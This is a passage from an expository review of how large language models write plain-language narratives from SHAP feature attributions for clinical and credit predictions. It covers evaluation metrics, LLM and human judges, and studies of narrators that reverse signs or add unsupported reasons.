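> 2. Blood urea: 11 mmol/L (median 6). Raised the estimate by 5 points.
> 3. Asthma: yes (recorded in 9% of patients). Lowered the estimate by 4 points.
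>
> All other features combined: raised the estimate by 2 points.

### Instructions and whether the narrator followed them

The rest of the prompt consists of instructions about content and format. These make unwanted text less likely, but nothing in the language model enforces them, and researchers have found narrators that break them.

Khalid and colleagues instruct the language model to use only the SHAP evidence and feature values in the prompt and not to add unsupported diagnoses. The report must give the decision, the ranked drivers, a short clinical interpretation, and cautions, in that order. This fixed order makes the cautions harder to leave out, but asking for a clinical interpretation may encourage claims that attributions cannot support.

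In one example, the predictive model labels a beat as an anomaly with 92% confidence. The report lists a wide QRS complex (the ECG's main spike) and an inverted T-wave as "strong indicators of a Premature Ventricular Contraction", a type of extra heartbeat. The diagnosis is correct for this beat, but the label in the prompt was only "anomaly", so the diagnosis must have come from the narrator's general knowledge. The report on a normal beat cites "a stable RR-interval" (the time between beats), but the explanation lists only one interval, 780 milliseconds, which can't show that the rhythm is stable.

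Khalid and colleagues showed reports like these to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and ten found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear. None of the five survey questions covered whether the text matched the SHAP values, so the answers are evidence only of plausibility.

Wang and colleagues' system has stricter rules, which forbid the narrator from producing new diagnoses, treatment recommendations, causal inferences or unsupported medical conclusions. Wang and colleagues write that they checked every narrative by hand against the model's outputs, but they don't give the number of narratives or errors, so readers can't tell whether the narrator followed the rules or the manual check caught its violations.

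Even people find the ban on causal inferences difficult to follow. When Wang and colleagues themselves discuss a 72-year-old patient, they write that persistent pain and "increased physiological vulnerability" contributed to his poor outcome, but the attributions can show only that certain features raised his predicted risk.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the narrator's task as rephrasing the model's outputs without inferring anything new, but they also want it to link the patient's characteristics to established medical knowledge, which means adding reasons. A medical student and a graduate student independently checked 100 randomly chosen narratives against the patient records, the cohort statistics and the SHAP rankings. Both found an error in only one narrative, which gave a figure as 92 instead of 93.

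This is a good result, though a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The check may also have been too lenient. In Ahmed and colleagues' example, the students confirmed a narrative's main risk factor by looking for it at or near the top of the SHAP summary plot, which covers all patients. A narrative could therefore pass by naming the factor that usually matters most, even if a different factor mattered most for that patient. The single wrong number also reduced the score to 99 out of 100 on all four criteria, including logical coherence and agreement with the attributions, so the students seem to have judged each narrative as a whole instead of scoring the criteria separately.

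The patients' data also contained errors that a strict check might have revealed. The language model Llama 3 had sorted free-text notes on housing into categories such as "homeless" and "family support", and was right only 63% of the time. If the narratives mentioned housing often, comparing them with the original notes should have revealed more than one mistake.

Boulanger restricts the narrator, a Claude model, to summarising the risk score and its attributions, and does not let it diagnose. Software checks each number in the narrative against the prompt and replaces the text with a fixed template if fewer than 90% match. Boulanger found that the safeguards made no difference in a test on 180 narratives. The software could not have caught the "rising" troponin because it checks only numbers. He doesn't report how often the narrator made things up, because clinicians would have to judge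 the text and have not yet done so.

### What changes when the prompt includes attributions

Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, tested what the attributions contribute. Using records from 120 intensive care admissions in Boston, they gave GPT-4o either the patient data alone, the data plus an XGBoost model's predicted risk of death, or the data plus the risk and the SHAP values. They combined each version with three prompt styles, producing 1,080 responses. GPT-4o had to interpret the risk factors, recommend examinations and treatment, plan the follow-up and write a summary.

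Claude 3.7 Sonnet then graded the responses on 25 items covering qualities such as precision, applicability and comprehensiveness. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Style of prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With predicted risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed tasks and constraints | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed tasks over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

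Adding the risk and the SHAP values raised the score by 1.2 to 5.3 points. All three gains were statistically significant, but the style of the prompt had a much larger effect. Without any attributions, the five-turn conversation scored 20 points higher than the simple request. Yeh and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since the responses from the conversation were already good.

The score measures the clinical quality of the responses, not whether they matched the SHAP values. A response could get the signs of several SHAP values wrong and still recommend sensible tests. One could check whether GPT-4o used the attributions by giving it another patient's SHAP values. If the score rose as much as it did with the patient's own values, the gain would have come from something other than the information about this prediction, such as GPT-4o writing more when it gets more input.

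It is also unclear whether the grader can reliably detect a one-point difference. In an earlier comparison of 90 responses, Claude's scores agreed almost perfectly with those of clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those responses came from all three prompt styles and varied widely in quality. Two graders can agree closely on such a mixed set and still disagree about small differences between similar responses.

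In a second experiment, Yeh and colleagues gave eight language models the same kind of data for 360 admissions. GPT-5 mini scored 96.0 and GPT-4o mini 83.5. In the example they show, both models identified the same major risk factors from the SHAP ranking, but GPT-5 mini also added possible causes, disease mechanisms and alternative diagnoses. These additions may be useful to a doctor, but nothing in the attribution table supports them. Developers who rely on a score that favours such additions could end up choosing the model that adds the most.

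### Retrieved guidelines, cohort statistics and notes

Some developers use retrieval to try to give the narrator's added reasons better support. Software searches documents, such as clinical guidelines or the patient's notes, and copies relevant passages into the prompt. The narrator can then base a medical statement on a source that the reader can check, instead of on what it learned in training.

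There is some evidence that web searches improve the medical accuracy of language models. In the previous version of MedROAD, the language model proposed diagnoses and cited the literature. Two physicians assessed 50 cases, and Boulanger reports that 89% of the citations were accurate, 7% slightly misdescribed the cited paper, and 4% were invented or wrong. Requiring the model to verify clinical content with a web search reduced the overall rate of made-up content from about 10% to about 3%, but responses took three to five times as long. Boulanger cautions that most of these results do not carry over to the new version, where the language model has a different task.

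Even an accurate guideline contains no information about the predictive model. If the software retrieves a passage stating that low blood pressure makes death from pneumonia more likely, it would retrieve the same passage for models A and B, because the patient is the same. Her blood pressure raised model A's estimate by 3 points but had no effect on model B's. A narrator given the passage and her reading of 86 mmHg may well still list low blood pressure among the reasons for model B's score. That explanation would cite a real source, which makes the mistake about the model harder to notice.

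Cohort statistics have the same limitation. Ahmed and colleagues' evaluators were to check statements such as "92% of patients with elevated heart rate return within 30 days" against the data. Such a statement, if true, describes what happened to patients, but the predictive model might still have given heart rate little weight for a particular patient, perhaps because the number of recent visits already provided most of the same information.

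The patient's notes can also contain facts that the predictive model never received. If a note mentions that a patient is homeless but the model's input for home environment was "Unclear/Other", homelessness cannot have raised the score. Ahmed and colleagues' evaluators were to look for mentions of homelessness in the source documents, so they would have passed a narrative that attributed this patient's score to homelessness. To catch the error, they would have had to compare the claim with the model's input.

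Developers can make this kind of error less likely by putting the attributions and the retrieved text in separate sections of the prompt and asking for matching sections in the narrative, perhaps headed "What moved the estimate" and "Medical background". If the narrator follows the instruction, low blood pressure would appear only under the second heading for model B.

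## Measuring whether a narrative matches the attributions

People can check narratives by hand, as Ahmed and colleagues' two students did, but this is slow, and the result depends on how strict the readers are. In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed an automatic method in which a second language model, the extraction model, lists the claims in the narrative. Ordinary code then compares those claims with the attribution table, so the extraction model doesn't have to decide whether a claim is correct.

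### Extracting the claims and comparing them with the table

The extraction model receives the narrative, a description of the task and the names of all the features, but not their attributions, so it can't copy the right answers from them. For each feature the narrative mentions, the model lists the rank in importance, the sign of the effect, the measured value and the added reason. It leaves the value or reason empty if the narrative doesn't give one.

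Suppose that a narrator received the four largest attributions for the invented pneumonia patient in model A and wrote:

> Her age, 97, raised the estimated risk most, followed by her high blood urea. Her asthma also raised it, because asthma weakens the lungs, and her low blood pressure raised it slightly.

The following table shows what the extraction model should find, with the correct entry in brackets.

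| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value | Added reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 (1) | + (+) | 97 (79) | none |
| Raised blood urea | 2 (2) | + (+) | not stated (11) | none |
| Asthma | 3 (3) | + (−) | yes (yes) | "Asthma weakens the lungs" |
| Low blood pressure | 4 (4) | + (+) | not stated (86) | none |

The code then calculates rank accuracy, sign accuracy and value accuracy with the same formula:

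$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j:\,x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^*)$$

Here *n* is the number of features in the narrative, and *m* is the number of features with an empty entry (∅). The narrative's rank, sign or value for feature *j* is *x*ⱼ, the correct one is *x*ⱼ\*, and δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The narrative above has a rank accuracy of 4/4. Its sign accuracy is 3/4 because it wrongly says that asthma raises the risk. Its value accuracy is 1/2 because it gives values for only two features, age and asthma, and gets the age wrong.

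The sign of an attribution depends on the outcome it refers to. "Asthma improved her chance of survival" and "asthma lowered her risk of death" describe the same attribution, but an extraction model could easily give them opposite signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore tell the narrator to describe all effects relative to the same outcome.

Rank accuracy can be misleading, because one misplaced feature also changes the rank of at least one other. If the narrator mentions asthma before urea, both have the wrong rank, and the score drops to 2/4. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention Kendall's tau as a possible alternative. It is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

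| Mistake in the narrative | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma raised the risk | 3/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Urea and asthma swapped | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Age and low blood pressure swapped | 4/4 | 2/4 | −0.67 |
| Low blood pressure moved from last to first | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0.00 |

Urea and asthma have attributions of similar size (0.05 and −0.04), so swapping them hardly misleads anyone. Swapping age and low blood pressure presents the weakest of the four features as the strongest, but both mistakes get the same rank accuracy. The last narrative gets the lowest score, even though three of its four features are in the right order relative to each other.

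### Values that the narrative doesn't state

A narrator may write "high blood urea" without giving the number. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues don't want to discourage this, because text full of numbers is hard to read, so they leave unstated values out of the average. The researchers He and Martens use the same three measures but count unstated values as correct. The pneumonia narrative states two values, one of them wrong, and leaves two unstated. Its value accuracy is 1/2 = 0.50 if unstated values are left out and 3/4 = 0.75 if they count as correct.

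More generally, if a narrative states a share *s* of the values and gets a share *a* of those right, the first rule gives *a* and the second gives 1 − *s*(1 − *a*). The second score therefore rises when a narrator states fewer values, even if those values are no more accurate, and it is perfect for a narrator that replaces every number with "high" or "low".

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses the first rule again, so its value accuracies aren't comparable with He and Martens's, although both papers use the same name for the measure. It also measures value accuracy for any features outside the top three that a narrative mentions, and separately checks whether the narrative states the predicted probability correctly.

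### How often the extraction model is wrong

To test whether their method catches faulty narratives, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced 60 of them by randomly shuffling the SHAP values among the four features before giving the table to GPT-4o. They then compared the narratives with the original table, using GPT-4o as the extraction model too. The method found a rank or sign error in all 60.

The opposite test used 60 narratives written by members of the research team. The method flagged eight. On inspection, seven contained mistakes or were too ambiguous to have a clear rank or sign, and one was a false alarm. The 52 unflagged narratives were assumed to be correct, which makes one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

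These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with missing up to about 6% of faulty narratives, and one false alarm in 53 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. The faulty narratives were also easy to catch. A random shuffle of four values leaves one in place on average, so a typical narrative had about three features with the wrong attribution, and the method only had to notice one. An extraction model that missed half of all errors, independently, would still flag seven out of eight narratives with three errors. The test doesn't show how often the method would catch a narrative whose only mistake is the sign of asthma's attribution.

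He and Martens nonetheless rely on this test when they leave missed errors out of their analysis. They say that checking all the unflagged narratives by hand would be impractical.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* reports a more realistic check. The researchers had five language models write narratives about credit, education and employment decisions, used a Grok model from a different provider to extract the information from them, and checked the extractions for 100 randomly chosen narratives by hand. The extraction was entirely correct for 94 narratives. The other six had one error each: three wrong values, one wrong sign, one mistake about which features were in the top three, and one missed probability. Each narrative should yield at least ten items (a rank, sign and value for each of three features, plus the probability), so fewer than 1% of the items were wrong.

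Vague wording causes many of the remaining errors. In one of He and Martens's examples, about a football team's chances of winning an award, the narrative lists four features in the right order, but it describes the second as "slightly" improving the odds and the third as giving a "minor" boost. These words don't show which effect was larger. A person would probably go by the order of the sentences, but some extraction models didn't. Another narrative introduces the fourth and least important feature with "most critically", which contradicts the order of the sentences.

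Different extraction models resolve such cases differently, and He and Martens obtained different rank accuracies for the same 100 narratives depending on which model they used. Even when they repeated the extraction with the same model and minimized its randomness, the number of faulty narratives changed from 31 to 30. They therefore had five language models extract the claims independently and used the majority answer for each item.

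False alarms matter more as narrators improve. Suppose the method catches every faulty narrative and wrongly flags 1 in 53 correct ones. If 30 of 100 narratives are faulty, it flags about 31, nearly all of them correctly. If only 3 are faulty, it flags about 5, and more than a third of those are false alarms. A comparison of two very good narrators may therefore mostly reflect which one writes sentences that are easier to extract.

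### Added reasons and perplexity

The extraction model also lists the reasons added in the narrative, but these can't be checked against the table. A narrative with a false reason for every feature can therefore still have perfect rank, sign and value accuracy.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score the added reasons by their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

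$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the language model gives to token *i* after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 80, the perplexity would be 80. Because language models have learned from a lot of mostly sensible text, a model was expected to give a lower probability to an unreasonable statement. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

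This worked in a first test, in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues rewrote 47 added reasons from narratives by hand to make them unreasonable. The perplexity rose for 42 and fell slightly for 5. One of the five was about whether an active social life helps or harms a student's grades, which people could argue either way.

Perplexity didn't work as a test of reasons that narrators wrote themselves. When the researchers gave narrators a table with its order and signs reversed, the added reasons should have become less sensible and had higher perplexity. For Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, perplexity fell in every run. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose in some runs and fell in others. A person who rewrites a sentence to be unreasonable states the opposite, whereas a narrator given an odd attribution writes the most plausible explanation it can. Plausible text has low perplexity, so the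 measure doesn't flag the added reasons that are most likely to fool a reader. Perplexity also changes with spelling and unusual phrasing, which have nothing to do with whether a reason is true.

He and Martens repeated the attempt in a pilot experiment, found only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret, and dropped the measure.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also measured how similar generated narratives were to human-written ones about the same prediction. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For 42 of the 60 human narratives, the most similar GPT-4o narrative was the one about the same prediction. But the average similarity was roughly 0.93, where 1 means identical, and reversing the order and signs in the table lowered it by only about 0.01 or less. The narratives still mentioned the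 same features and used mostly the same words, and a reversed sign often changes only one word, such as "raised" to "lowered".

### Omitted features and coverage

The accuracy formula averages only over the features the narrative mentions. A narrative consisting only of the sentence "Her age raised the risk most" has perfect rank and sign accuracy, although it leaves out most of the explanation. The formula also ignores any feature the predictive model doesn't have, so inventing a smoking history wouldn't lower the score.

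Coverage measures omissions. It is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to features in the narrative:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in F}|\phi_i|}$$

*M* is the set of features the narrative mentions, and *F* is the set of all features. For the pneumonia patient in model A, the absolute attributions add up to 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.20. The sentence that mentions only age covers 0.07/0.20, or 35%. The narrative about the 97-year-old covers 0.19/0.20, or 95%, because it leaves out only the respiratory rate.

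That narrative describes asthma as raising the risk, but the direction doesn't affect its coverage, because the formula uses absolute values and only checks whether the feature appears. The coverage would still be 95% if all four signs were wrong.

Narrators with similar coverage can differ widely in how often they get the signs right. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses a simpler version of coverage, the share of the three most important features that a narrative mentions. GPT-4o mini mentioned 97.0% of them but got only 71.2% of the signs right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 99.9% and got 98.6% of the signs right.

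### NEURON

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, report both coverage and a score from a language model judge. Their system predicts whether patients with acute heart failure in intensive care will die in hospital. They used 13,659 stays, 2,103 of which ended in death, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records.

The predictive models use 18 features, such as age, blood urea and urine output, together with features based on SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that organises clinical terms into a hierarchy. Software turns a patient's SNOMED codes into 32 numbers that represent their position in the hierarchy, and also counts the codes in each category. With these additions, the AUC of the XGBoost model rose from 0.73 to 0.77. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.)

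The narrator is the open-weight model Qwen2.5 14B. Its prompt contains the SHAP feature ranking with the direction of each effect, the patient's measurements, the SNOMED terms, clinical notes from the stay, and a hand-made list of thresholds and typical effects for the 18 features. Ordinary code writes the passages about the predictive model's main features and the patient's values before they go into the prompt, so the narrator has little opportunity to get them wrong.

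Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the narrative 30 times with the same SHAP values, patient data and retrieved evidence. Average coverage was high, at 0.942, but the denominator in their formula, unlike the one above, leaves out features with an absolute attribution below 0.01 and all 32 SNOMED position numbers, which have no clinical meaning on their own. If those position numbers accounted for 30% of the total attribution, for example, the narrative would cover only about 66% of it.

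Chandrasekaran and colleagues also calculated completeness, the share of required features for which the narrative gives the name, value and direction correctly. It was 0.718, so more than a quarter of the required features had at least one of these wrong or missing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they compared each narrative with a newly sampled set of SHAP values instead of the ones the narrator had received. The two sets were very similar, but a narrator could still lose points for correctly reporting its input.

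For the "human-aligned score", gpt-oss-20b, another open-weight model, rated the narratives and a text version of the SHAP output on four criteria. The score is the unweighted average of the four ratings. No people took part, and an assessment by clinicians is still to come.

| Criterion | SHAP output | Narrative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.008 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | 0.145 |
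| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | 0.321 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 | 0.523 |
| **Human-aligned score** | **0.558** | **0.807** | **0.249** |

The narrative's lead over SHAP comes almost entirely from plausibility, usefulness and sensemaking (whether the text organises the important features into an interpretation). Faithfulness contributes less than 1% of the lead. The difference in faithfulness is 0.008, far smaller than the variation between runs, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that the narratives outperform SHAP on this measure too.

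The SHAP output received only 0.753 for faithfulness, which is odd because the text simply restates the attributions and should be close to perfectly faithful. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that the resampled SHAP values may partly explain the low rating. The judge may also have marked down a bare list for being hard to follow. In either case, a developer can't tell from the rating how many signs are wrong.

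Another of their scores, clinical plausibility, averaged 0.683 and compares each narrative with medical thresholds and expected directions. A low score is ambiguous, because a narrator that correctly reported model A's minus sign for asthma would also lose points for contradicting medical knowledge.

The small uncertainty ranges around all these scores reflect how much the narrative changes when the narrator writes it again from the same data, not how much the scores would vary between patients.

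Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, despite explicit rules and five sources of information, the narrator still made things up and added facts that weren't in its input. In some runs, a smaller narrator, Gemma 3 4B, wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and circulation, although the data showed otherwise. Such a sentence would count towards coverage because it mentions both features, but completeness would catch the error if the drugs were among the required features.

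The additions in the larger narrator's published example are milder claims that high blood urea suggests a combined heart and kidney problem and that low oxygen is probably due to fluid in the lungs. These may be good medical inferences, but they are reasons the narrator added, and neither coverage nor completeness takes them into account.

### Language models as judges

An extraction model is easier to check than a judge because a person can compare its list with the narrative line by line, whereas a judge's rating of 0.76 can't be broken down. He and Martens decided against a judge because its ratings depend heavily on the prompt's wording and can be inconsistent. A judge can also make mistakes when it lacks context. Zytek and colleagues' grader rejected correct comparisons because it had no information about the usual file size.

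*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 on a large scale to rate the output of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The outputs were mostly lists of features and values, not narratives. For comparison, 48 people rated six explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is fairly strong, but it comes from a single case.

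The judge was much less reliable on faithfulness. For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared its ratings with a removal test like the one Zhou and colleagues used, in which more faithful explanations should score higher. The correlation was −0.127 overall and −0.004 for classification tasks alone. GPT-5.4 couldn't run the predictive model, so it couldn't directly check which features mattered.

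GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.749) with how stable the ranking of features was under small changes to the input. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated. The prompt also named the method, so SHAP's reputation may have influenced the ratings.

This experiment is about whether attributions match the model. A judge that receives the attribution table might do better at checking whether a narrative matches the attributions, because it has the information it needs. But a developer would still have to test the judge on narratives with known errors, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did with their extraction model.

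### People as judges

Human ratings of accuracy aren't necessarily more reliable. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 experts in AI and 11 laypeople to rate answers to users' questions about credit and diabetes predictions. For each of 20 questions, participants gave one answer from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, plausibility, usefulness and factual correctness. The instructions were to treat any information that wasn't in the context as incorrect, however plausible, so an added reason counted as an error.

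The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

| Criterion | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.466 | 0.492 |
| Plausibility | 0.336 | 0.375 |
| Usefulness | 0.556 | 0.421 |
| Factual correctness | 0.018 | 0.036 |

The raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was coherent or useful, but hardly at all on whether it was correct. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because Feustel and colleagues calculated them from the three raters in each group who agreed most. Agreement may have been low partly because experts gave most template answers high marks, and alpha tends to be low when ratings vary little. Technical faults, including SHAP charts that failed to appear, also left some ratings incomplete.

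Experts' average ratings for factual correctness still differed widely on answers about SHAP values, at 4.55 for the template and 2.35 for the language model. The experts agreed more on these answers, although agreement was still low at 0.295. The system had flipped the chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the predicted outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes interpreted the colours in the usual way and got the direction wrong.

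Laypeople noticed less than the experts did. They rated the same answers 3.91 and 3.29, a difference that could be due to chance, and still preferred the language model's version. Across all types of explanation, they rated the language model as slightly more correct than the template, while the experts rated it clearly lower. A hospital that asked patients whether its narratives were accurate could therefore be reassured even if the language model writing them often reversed signs.

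Feustel and colleagues suggest trying yes-or-no judgements of correctness instead of a five-point scale. Two people looking at the same attribution table may disagree about whether a narrative deserves a 3 or a 4 for accuracy, but they should be able to agree on whether it says that asthma raised the risk.

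## How narratives depart from the attributions they are given

A narrator can contradict the attribution table in its prompt. In an example from He and Martens, a narrative about a student's exam contains three such errors. According to the table, the student's weekend drinking lowered the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it raised it. The narrator also swapped the ranks of two features, how often the student went out and how many classes the student had failed, and gave the score for going out as 5 instead of 4.

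A narrator can also name a feature that isn't in the table, usually because the prompt contains more than the table. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens trained a model to predict which students would fail, without using the students' health as an input. The narrator's prompt included each student's health, with a note that the model hadn't used it. The narrator, GPT-4o mini, still told one student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school", which may be true but can't have been a reason for the prediction.

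Causal wording is harder to catch, because every number and sign in the narrative can be right. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained to a loan applicant why a model had put their credit risk at 70%, when the limit for approval was 25%. Claude correctly reported that the 48-month loan term counted most against the applicant, and its narrative scored 100% for signs, order and values. The prompt had asked what the applicant should do next, so Claude then advised that "the most impactful step would be to request a significantly shorter loan duration".

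The SHAP value doesn't support this advice. Finding out whether the predicted risk falls below 25% would require rerunning the model with a shorter loan. Even if it did fall, the applicant might not become more likely to repay. A shorter loan has higher instalments, and some people ask for 48 months because they can't afford those.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, August 2026) gives another example of the difference between an attribution and a cause. In its credit model, an earlier default ranks 16th of 17 features by SHAP, while the lender's own loan grade ranks second. The grade already reflects earlier defaults, so including them separately adds little to the model's predictions. A refusal letter that cites the grade and omits the default would describe the model accurately but wouldn't tell the applicant the underlying reason.

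### How common the errors are

In October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. The decisions were hypothetical but based on the predictions of models trained on real records. Each language model received the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often it got their signs and order right, and the accuracy of all the values it stated.

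| Narrator | Values | Signs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Wrong values were fairly rare, and most ordering errors (82%) only put the right three features in the wrong order. Sign errors varied most between narrators, with the two cheapest models getting about a quarter of the signs wrong. In 86% of all sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal.

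### Reversing the signs and order in the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already found in 2024 that sign errors follow a pattern. They saw this with the reversed tables they also used to test perplexity. Before giving a table to the narrator, they reversed the order of the four most important features and gave each one the opposite sign. The sizes of the SHAP values stayed in place, and each feature kept its measured value, average and description. For the invented pneumonia patient in model A, this would give the following table.

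| Position | Original table | Reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, +0.07 | Low blood pressure, −0.07 |
| 2 | Raised blood urea, +0.05 | Asthma, +0.05 |
| 3 | Asthma, −0.04 | Raised blood urea, −0.04 |
| 4 | Low blood pressure, +0.03 | Age, −0.03 |

The narratives were then compared with the original table. A narrator that copied the reversed table perfectly would match none of the original signs, but one that miscopied a reversed sign would restore the original by accident. Since the narrators got at most about 4% of signs wrong with unaltered tables, such mistakes should restore at most about 4% of the original signs.

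Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran the experiment four times on 60 predictions about football awards, credit and school results. The table shows the lowest and highest result from those runs.

| Narrator | Signs wrong with the unaltered table | Original signs restored with the reversed table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
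| Mistral Large (2024) | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |

All four narrators restored between 15% and 31% of the signs, far more than expected. For credit decisions alone, Llama restored 40%. Yet the narrators followed the rest of the table closely. Only 1% to 6% of features appeared at their original rank, and about 98% of the stated values were correct. General inaccuracy is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have caused more errors in order and values too.

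Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that a narrator given an unreasonable table of attributions departs from its instructions so that the text will be plausible. A reader told that scoring five goals reduced a team's chance of an award would suspect a mistake, and a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which goals help. They relate this to a known problem in question answering, where a language model given a passage that contradicts what it learned in training sometimes ignores the passage and answers from its training.

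As a first check of this hypothesis, they pooled 320 narratives about students (20 students, four narrators and four runs) and counted how often the narrators restored each feature's sign. The narrators did so at the highest rate for the number of classes a student had previously failed. This fits the hypothesis, since it is hard to think of a reason why past failures would help a student pass, and easier to find one for the other features.

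The restored signs also went in the intuitive direction. For example, narrators changed the table's claim that going out a lot helps a student into the claim that it hurts. But this is weak evidence, for a reason that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out themselves. The sign of a SHAP value depends strongly on whether the person is above or below average. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is simply

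$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where *wᵢ* is the model's weight for feature *i*, *xᵢ* is the person's value and *x̄ᵢ* is the average. If the weight for past failures is negative, students with more failures than average get a minus sign and the others get a plus. Their random forest isn't linear, but its SHAP values have a similar pattern. Reversing the table flips all these signs, so any mistake, even a random one, restores the sign that the model originally had. Because the model learned from real students, that sign is usually the intuitive one.

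The high rate for past failures is better evidence, but it comes from 20 students in one data set. The restored signs also have other possible explanations. The prompt contained the predicted probability, and the paper doesn't mention changing it. If it was left unchanged, a team with a high predicted chance would have had many minus signs in its table, and a narrator could have restored some signs to match the prediction, without knowing anything about football. The extraction model, GPT-4o, may also have misread some odd statements as their sensible opposites. The researchers had tested whether it noticed that a narrative was faulty, but not how often it extracted counterintuitive signs correctly.

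### Later models and unaltered tables

The narrators in that experiment were all 2024 models, and real attribution tables are rarely so absurd. However, He and Martens found the same behaviour with a later model and real tables. They had a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 write 100 narratives and sorted the 31 faulty ones by cause. The two main categories were counterintuitive attributions and errors with no identifiable reason. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of success, but the narrator described it as a disadvantage. Another narrative with this kind of error was still wrong after a newer version of DeepSeek revised it with explicit instructions on what to correct.

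He and Martens identified these causes by reading the narratives. When a narrative gives an odd attribution the wrong sign, the error could also be a slip unrelated to the oddness, so a stronger test would compare error rates for odd and ordinary attributions.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide some evidence of this sort. In their data on German loans from the 1970s, three things that sound bad counted in the applicant's favour: having no current account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. These three features accounted for 43% of all sign errors in the loan narratives. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got them right in 80% to 94% of cases, so the error is much less common in more capable models.

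A high average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 4 in 100 attributions are counterintuitive, and a narrator ignores the signs in the table and always gives the sign a textbook would suggest. It would get every counterintuitive attribution wrong but still have a sign accuracy of 96%. A narrator that made this mistake on only 30% of the counterintuitive attributions would lose 1.2 percentage points. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of narrators include counterintuitive values.

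### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the real case behind the minus sign for asthma in model A. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model with readable rules had learned from the same data a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

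The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of them home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned this pattern or other dangerous ones that nobody had discovered.

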